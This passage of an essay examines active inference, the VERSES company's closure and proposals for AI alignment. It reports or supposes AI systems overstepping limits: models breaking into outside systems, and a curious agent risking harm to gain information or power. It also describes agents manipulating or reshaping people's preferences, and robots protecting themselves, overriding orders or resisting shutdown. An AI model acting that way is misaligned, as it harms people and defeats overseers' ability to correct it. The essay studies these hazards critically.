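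In August 2025 Friston told VERSES that the company's recent simulations had impressed him, on both machine learning benchmarks and tests of physical intelligence. He said the next step was to get somebody to look at the results and imagine what the method could do in another field or with more money. The 2026 work on planning by Nuijten and colleagues still used small simulated environments. AXIOM's code and games are public, so an outside group could check the scores and try the program on harder tasks.

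### What scale has achieved

Large neural networks, meanwhile, can now do much more than play simple video games. In July 2025, an experimental language model from OpenAI and a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini each solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. That score earns a human contestant a gold medal.

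Friston said that data and parameters are the wrong measure of progress. If he was predicting that larger networks would stop gaining important abilities, he was wrong, and no result from AXIOM or the frozen lake is comparable to the contest score. His remark still holds as a complaint about efficiency, because the score doesn't show how much data and computing power went into reaching it. Contest problems are also clearly stated and known to have solutions, whereas AXIOM had to learn how an unfamiliar world behaves from a few thousand frames.

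Friston's point about uncertainty is harder to judge. Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which fits the claim that such systems don't track their own uncertainty. But a network may have a measure of its uncertainty and still answer confidently because its training favoured answering.

Caution doesn't prove good judgement either, because a model that refused every question would never state a falsehood. To show that it represents uncertainty in Friston's sense, a model would have to decline the questions it would get wrong, answer the ones it would get right, and look for the missing facts when it could.

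Research is a harder test of that last ability, because the researcher has to decide which experiment to run next. Beck told Machine Learning Street Talk that designing experiments was the next major milestone for AI in science, and that he saw no major obstacle to automating it apart from safety. An agent built to seek information ought to be good at this, but showing that it does better than a large network would require testing both on the same research tasks, and AXIOM cannot read a research paper or write code.

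Beck also described a cycle in which a critic names something AI can't do, developers change the training or the architecture until it can, and the critic moves on to something else. He thinks there will always be something AI can't do. This cycle makes any single failure a weak argument against large networks, unless the critic can explain why more training or a modest design change won't fix it.

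### The end of AI research at VERSES

VERSES was trying to sell active inference as a product called Genius, which would make predictions and decisions for businesses under uncertainty. In February 2026, the company announced that its founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, had resigned for personal reasons and left the board. David Scott became interim chief executive and promised to turn its research into products and bring in revenue soon, starting with financial services.

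Four months later, on 18 June, VERSES AI (2026) announced that it would end its AI research and development, citing its limited capital, conditions in the capital markets, the state of its product and the time it would take to earn revenue. Scott said the company had already been extremely short of cash when he took over, and that attempts to raise money, merge or sell assets had all failed. The president and the chief technology officer resigned over disagreements with the board, including over unpaid wages. In the same announcement, the company said Friston had resigned as chief scientist, but gave no clear reason.

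The company had problems that would have closed almost any business, even one with a good theory. Its closure doesn't change AXIOM's scores or the equations behind them, and a rising share price wouldn't have shown that brains minimize free energy.

The failure does count against a narrower claim, that active inference was ready to compete with deep learning in the market. VERSES itself said that its product was unfinished and that it had little prospect of early revenue. Its shortage of money also excuses the failure less than it would for a company training giant networks, because the appeal of Friston's approach was that it would need less data and computing power. Salaries and sales still cost money with any algorithm, so this is only modest evidence. It would be stronger if VERSES had shown customers a system that clearly beat neural networks at something they needed and had still found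 no buyers.

The closure also makes it harder to find out whether AXIOM works on a wider range of tasks. It won its first contest on games that suited it, and the obvious next step was to try it on games that didn't. The team best placed to do that has lost its employer's backing. Outside researchers can still use the published code, but until someone does, the lack of results on larger tasks could mean either that the method doesn't scale or that nobody has funded the tests.

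## What the theory implies for agency and alignment

Friston's complaint that language models lack agency depends on what an agent is, not on game scores or what happened to VERSES. Friston, Beck and the hosts of Machine Learning Street Talk disagree about what an agent is. Their disagreement matters for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values and intentions. Friston and Beck have each proposed a way to solve this problem.

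### Planning and strange particles

In Friston's account, agency grows out of minimizing surprise. Agency is clearest in organisms that seem to plan many steps ahead, according to Machine Learning Street Talk's notes to the January 2024 interview with him and Pitliya. While a thermostat only has to register the present temperature, a planner has to imagine and compare several futures, most of which will never happen. Curiosity requires the same ability, since an agent can't look for a fact unless it can imagine how finding it would change its beliefs.

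Friston also cares whether a system models itself. In his mathematics, a "particle" is anything with a Markov blanket, whatever its size. Some particles have no active states, and in others the active states affect the internal states directly. In a "strange" particle, the active states are hidden from the internal ones, so the system has to infer what it is doing from what it senses. A woman reaching for a light switch in the dark learns where her hand is from sensations in her arm. A strange particle needs a model that includes itself as a cause of events, which makes it appear autonomous.

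The word "apparent" matters because the mathematics describes a system that behaves as if it inferred its own actions, but doesn't show that the system has a sense of self. Friston points out in *The Physics of 'As If'* that the founding papers on the free-energy principle are full of phrases like "as if".

Friston thinks language models fall short of this. According to the notes for his appearance on another podcast, No Way Out, these models do not encode uncertainty, cannot plan over imagined futures, and so cannot truly act. That reasonably describes a program that continues a text and stops, but developers also run language models in loops, where the model requests a search or runs code, reads the result and picks its next step. Such a model chooses what data to gather, so one of Friston's reasons for denying it agency no longer applies. It is harder to say whether the model plans in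 his sense.

Others who use the theory are more willing to treat language models as agents of some kind. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit discussed a paper of his that calls language models "atypical active inference agents". Friston and colleagues suggested that one sign to look for is an AI asking people questions on its own initiative. Chatbots already appear to do this when they ask a user to clarify a request, but training could produce that habit without any curiosity.

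In September 2025, Friston suggested that intelligence exists only in a middle range of physical sizes, somewhere between atoms and planets, according to the notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Why Intelligence Can't Get Too Large* (2025). This isn't an argument against large language models, because it concerns physical size, not the number of parameters, and a data centre falls well inside the range.

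He also doubted that present computers could be conscious, and suggested that consciousness may need "mortal" computation, in which a machine's mind dies with its hardware because it can't be moved to another computer as ordinary software can. Since Friston treats intelligence and consciousness as different things, his doubt implies no limit on how well an ordinary computer could plan, and it could still do harm without being conscious.

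### Reading agency from behaviour

Beck sees no sharp line between agents and objects. In his January 2026 Machine Learning Street Talk interview, *Agency and Energy Based Models*, he says that if an agent is anything that executes a policy, then a rock is an agent, because a policy only relates inputs to outputs. When people call a system an agent, they are usually thinking of how it computes its policy. In his view, a system that plans is an agent, but behaviour alone can't show whether it plans. For example, a chess program that searches through possible games would play exactly like an enormous table listing the same moves.

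Scarfe's intuition was that a simple input-output function can't be an agent. He imagined recording only the steps a conscious system actually took, and argued that the recording would lack whatever agency the system had because it wouldn't consider alternatives. Beck agreed that considering alternatives is the fundamental feature of an agent, but doubted that anyone could detect it without looking inside the system.

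Beck's practical answer is to compare explanations. Suppose a plain function needs a huge number of parameters to reproduce some behaviour, while a model that searches through possible futures needs only about 40. Beck would use the simpler model and call the system an agent. He would grade agency by how sophisticated the internal states must be to produce the behaviour.

Scarfe reported that Duggar grades agency by the type of computation. Duggar counts a finite-state automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states, as a weak agent and a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory, as a strong one. Beck said that if forced to choose a measure, he would choose a similar one. But every real computer has finite memory and so is strictly speaking a finite-state automaton, which means Duggar's scale needs another way to rank actual machines.

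Beck's one strict requirement is that an agent must be physical. He would not call a perfect simulation of his brain an agent unless someone put it in his body. This requirement fits awkwardly with his view that agency is a matter of degree. A language model that controls a robot or a laboratory could also still meet it.

Steven Byrnes (2023) thinks active inference blurs the distinction between feedback control and prediction. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* compares a thermostat with a supercomputer that forecasts the weather. In the language of active inference, the thermostat "predicts" a steady temperature and turns on the heater to make the prediction come true, but only the supercomputer makes predictions in the ordinary sense. Byrnes then asks what happens if the thermostat's spring sticks, or if the heater can start only once an hour. He bets that people who think of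 the thermostat as a feedback device will answer easily, while those who think of it as a predictor will struggle.

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) accepts that feedback control is a good way to think about machines that engineers design piece by piece, but argues that it is less useful for brains and large neural networks, which grow through learning. Nobody knows what design the first very capable AI will have, so a vocabulary that covers all the possible designs could be valuable. The reply concedes that papers on the subject gloss over the step from the free-energy principle to active inference, and it describes active inference as merely inspired by the principle.

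Byrnes is right about the thermostat, but his objection counts mainly against the broader claim that everything with a boundary is predicting something. It is weaker against Friston's account of agency, which also treats explicit planning as especially important.

### Agents that share beliefs with people

Ethics took up almost fifty minutes of Machine Learning Street Talk's March 2023 episode, *Collective Intelligence*. The topics included whether people can be evil and the gap between "is" and "ought", meaning that a description of how things are doesn't settle how they should be. Any plan to derive an AI's goals from what people believe or do has to address this gap.

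The white paper behind the episode treats alignment as a matter of mutual understanding. Friston and colleagues propose that each AI hold explicit beliefs, along with its confidence in them, and share part of its generative model with people and other AIs so that they all divide the world into the same categories. They give the example of an elephant in a dark room. One person would need a long time to identify it by touch, but six people could do so quickly by telling one another about a trunk, a leg and a tail. This works only because they share those concepts.

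Each agent would then attend to the messages it expected to learn most from. This would make it curious about the people around it. By modelling how they see things, it would become what Friston and colleagues call "sympathetic". As people and machines came to share more of a model, they would also come to share goals.

The white paper, whose current version is dated January 2024, gives a timeframe of two years for sympathetic AI, which has now passed. In October 2024, *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, which Friston co-wrote, still described representing agents with different generative models as an ability "that remains to be developed".

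Even if somebody does develop it, the last step, from understanding people to sharing their goals, is weak. A swindler may understand his victims very well. *Possible Principles* concedes that empathy alone doesn't guarantee benevolence or safety, since an agent could use its model of other people to manipulate them. Even a benevolent agent might lie to someone for her own good.

A second danger comes from the objective. Friston and colleagues write that maximizing model evidence roughly means "making the world as predictable as possible". An AI can make people more predictable by learning about them or by narrowing what they do. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction, so a system may satisfy every stated preference by shaping what people want.

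Friston and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that each person knows something nobody else does, so a network of this kind has to protect individuality to work. That gives the machines a reason to value people as sources of information, but the reason would weaken as the machines learned what people know. The white paper also warns of lost diversity, relationships like those between predators and prey, and abuses of power. It proposes remedies including regulation and new social policies, because biased data will produce biased systems whatever the technology.

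### Wanting and expecting

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* makes the idea of alignment more exact. It defines a person's well-being as the log evidence for her model of the world:

$$\text{well-being} = \ln P(d)$$

Here $d$ is the data she encounters, and harm is the same quantity with a minus sign. An AI is aligned with her if its behaviour is probable under her model. This definition is attractive because her expectations are also her preferences in active inference, so an AI would only have to learn how she models the world.

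In December 2024 Byrnes added an objection to his essay, that people can want something without expecting it or expect it without wanting it. If a commuter's train is late 80% of the time and $P$ records what she expects, a late train gives her a well-being of $\ln 0.8$, or −0.22, and a punctual one gives her $\ln 0.2$, or −1.61. Because the late train scores higher, an AI that used this measure would try to keep her train late.

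In *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* (2026), Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston, in effect reply by pointing out that active inference programs keep two sets of probabilities, one for beliefs about hidden states and one for prior preferences over observations. The commuter can believe that her train is late while preferring that it be on time.

This answers Byrnes about the software, but it weakens the argument for alignment. If wants and expectations are separate, an AI that has learned what someone expects still has to find out what she wants, and her behaviour may not reveal it. She might take the early train because she likes the quiet or because she expects the later one to be delayed, and an AI that guessed wrong would try to improve the wrong thing.

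### Copying present outcomes, then changing them slightly

Beck told Machine Learning Street Talk that the danger lies in writing a reward function by hand. An AI told to end world hunger, for example, might do so by killing everyone. He would instead use maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Among the explanations that fit the observations, it picks the one that assumes the least beyond them.

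His procedure begins by estimating the distribution of actions and outcomes that people now produce, including how many go hungry. People then give the AI the reward function that would lead it to produce the same outcomes on average. Next, they change the target distribution a little, let the AI pursue the new target and check the consequences. If they like the results, they can change the target again.

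Beck said he likes to call this method active inference because the two are so similar. Both represent goals as a probability distribution over outcomes. But Beck's method doesn't involve curiosity, and a conventional reward maximizer could carry it out.

The proposal guards well against an AI ending hunger by killing people. Today's outcomes include billions of living people, so killing them would miss the target by a huge margin. But the proposal protects only outcomes that somebody measures. An AI could keep the overall hunger rate on target while moving hunger from one country to another, unless the target also recorded who was hungry.

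Copying the present preserves its harms, at least at first. Suppose 10% of people are hungry and the AI minimizes the KL divergence between the outcomes it produces and the target. Leaving 10% hungry scores 0, the best possible score, while feeding everyone scores 0.11. If people lower the target to 9%, the AI will aim for 9%.

An AI that simply pursued the most common outcome would feed everyone, because most people are fed, but by the same logic it would wipe out a religion that 10% of people practise. Frequencies alone don't distinguish a harm such as hunger from a harmless minority practice, so people have to make that judgement whenever they change the target. Beck's method therefore doesn't derive "ought" from "is", but it lets people move from one to the other in small steps.

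Small steps help if the damage shows up soon and people can undo it. They help less against slow changes, including changes in the people doing the judging. *Constructive Alignment* warns that a system aligned to a snapshot of people's preferences can misrepresent their longer-term values. The procedure also gives people much the same job that Beck worries about elsewhere in the interview, that of mere "reward function selectors" who approve or reject what machines do.

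### Misstated goals

Beck worries more about malicious people than about malicious AI, because algorithms "simply do what they are told", though he immediately added that people have to specify the objective and understand it. Much can still go wrong. Anthropic's September 2026 alignment assessment of its cybersecurity incidents describes Claude models that broke into real outside systems while recklessly pursuing their assigned tasks.

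Replacing rewards with prior preferences doesn't remove the problem, because people can misstate a preference as easily as a reward. Wilson and colleagues trace an active inference agent's odd behaviour to wrong beliefs, unusual preferences or bad assumptions in its model, never to its way of making decisions. So an agent with the wrong preferences will pursue them as rationally as its model allows.

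Describing an agent's preferences as a distribution makes it natural to specify how much is enough. An agent that prefers a room at about 20 degrees has no reason to heat it to 40. Friston and colleagues make a similar point when they describe intelligence as satisfying many constraints rather than maximizing one reward. But a designer can also write a reward that peaks at 20 degrees, so this advantage comes more from good specification than from active inference.

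A more useful difference is that the agent can be unsure what people prefer. Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, ask stakeholders to state their preferences over outcomes, and their framework allows for uncertainty about both those preferences and the world. They tested it with simulated self-driving vehicles, where software gatekeepers estimated the risk to nearby traffic and changed a vehicle's driving policy when the risk was too high. But preferences about collisions are unusually easy to state, and most people agree on them.

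Wilson and colleagues also argue that an observer can inspect an active inference agent's beliefs and preferences and reconstruct why it acted. This would help people find a misstated goal, but it depends on their being able to interpret the model's variables, which is easy for a model of a small maze and much harder for a model of a whole society.

### Curiosity and self-protection as hazards

An agent that values information may do harm to get it. Beck joked that an AI running a laboratory might decide that the most informative experiment was to set off a nuclear weapon, and he wants safety constraints before AIs run experiments. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* argues, by contrast, that expected free energy encourages caution. The agent avoids outcomes that its preferences make improbable, and it might ask a user what she meant before acting. Both can be true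 of the same agent, because its preferences will make it cautious only about the dangers they cover, and its curiosity may still lead it to cause other harm.

Wilson and colleagues studied how curiosity affects an agent's control over its surroundings. They measured this control with empowerment, the most information that an agent's choice of action can carry about what it observes next. Their simulated agent was in another T-shaped maze, with cheese on one side and a shock on the other. It could visit the cue, go left or go right, but going left or right trapped it there.

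At the start, left and right looked equally uncertain, so the agent had only two distinguishable options and an empowerment of 1 bit. After it visited the cue, all three actions had different expected results, and its empowerment rose to 1.585 bits. In the trap, its empowerment was zero. Wilson and colleagues conclude that seeking information increases control, and that as agents gain control, governance must shift from limiting them externally to shaping their preferences.

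The first conclusion is plausible and matters for safety, because a curious agent could then gain power without having power as a goal. The maze only weakly supports the second, since its walls confine the agent just as well after it has read the cue as before. The empowerment measure also depends on how the researchers describe the task. In a standard software version of the maze, which distinguishes 24 observations, empowerment is at its maximum from the start. If preferences were the only effective control left, a mistake in them would be much more serious.

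Wilson and colleagues suggest it might help to let the agent seek information only about outcomes it has preferences over. An agent that cared about cheese and shocks would then have no reason to investigate the rest of the building, unless it thought there was cheese there.

An agent can learn to protect itself without being given that goal. *Possible Principles* presents a thought experiment based on the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, in which a robot's only preference is that people come to little harm. Such a robot might learn to obey orders, because disobedience causes harm, and to protect itself, because it must exist to prevent harm. It would also override an order if it judged that the person would be better off. The paper therefore suggests limiting what such agents can do until they understand people well enough.

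A reward maximizer could learn to protect itself for the same reason, so this hazard isn't unique to active inference. Friston's approach could make it worse if engineers took literally the white paper's definition of intelligence as the capacity to generate evidence for one's own existence. A machine built to do that above all else would have a reason to resist being switched off. The software doesn't require such a goal. A designer could make the agent prefer to shut down when asked, but that preference would have to be strong enough that the agent complies and weak enough that the agent doesn't provoke people into switching it off.
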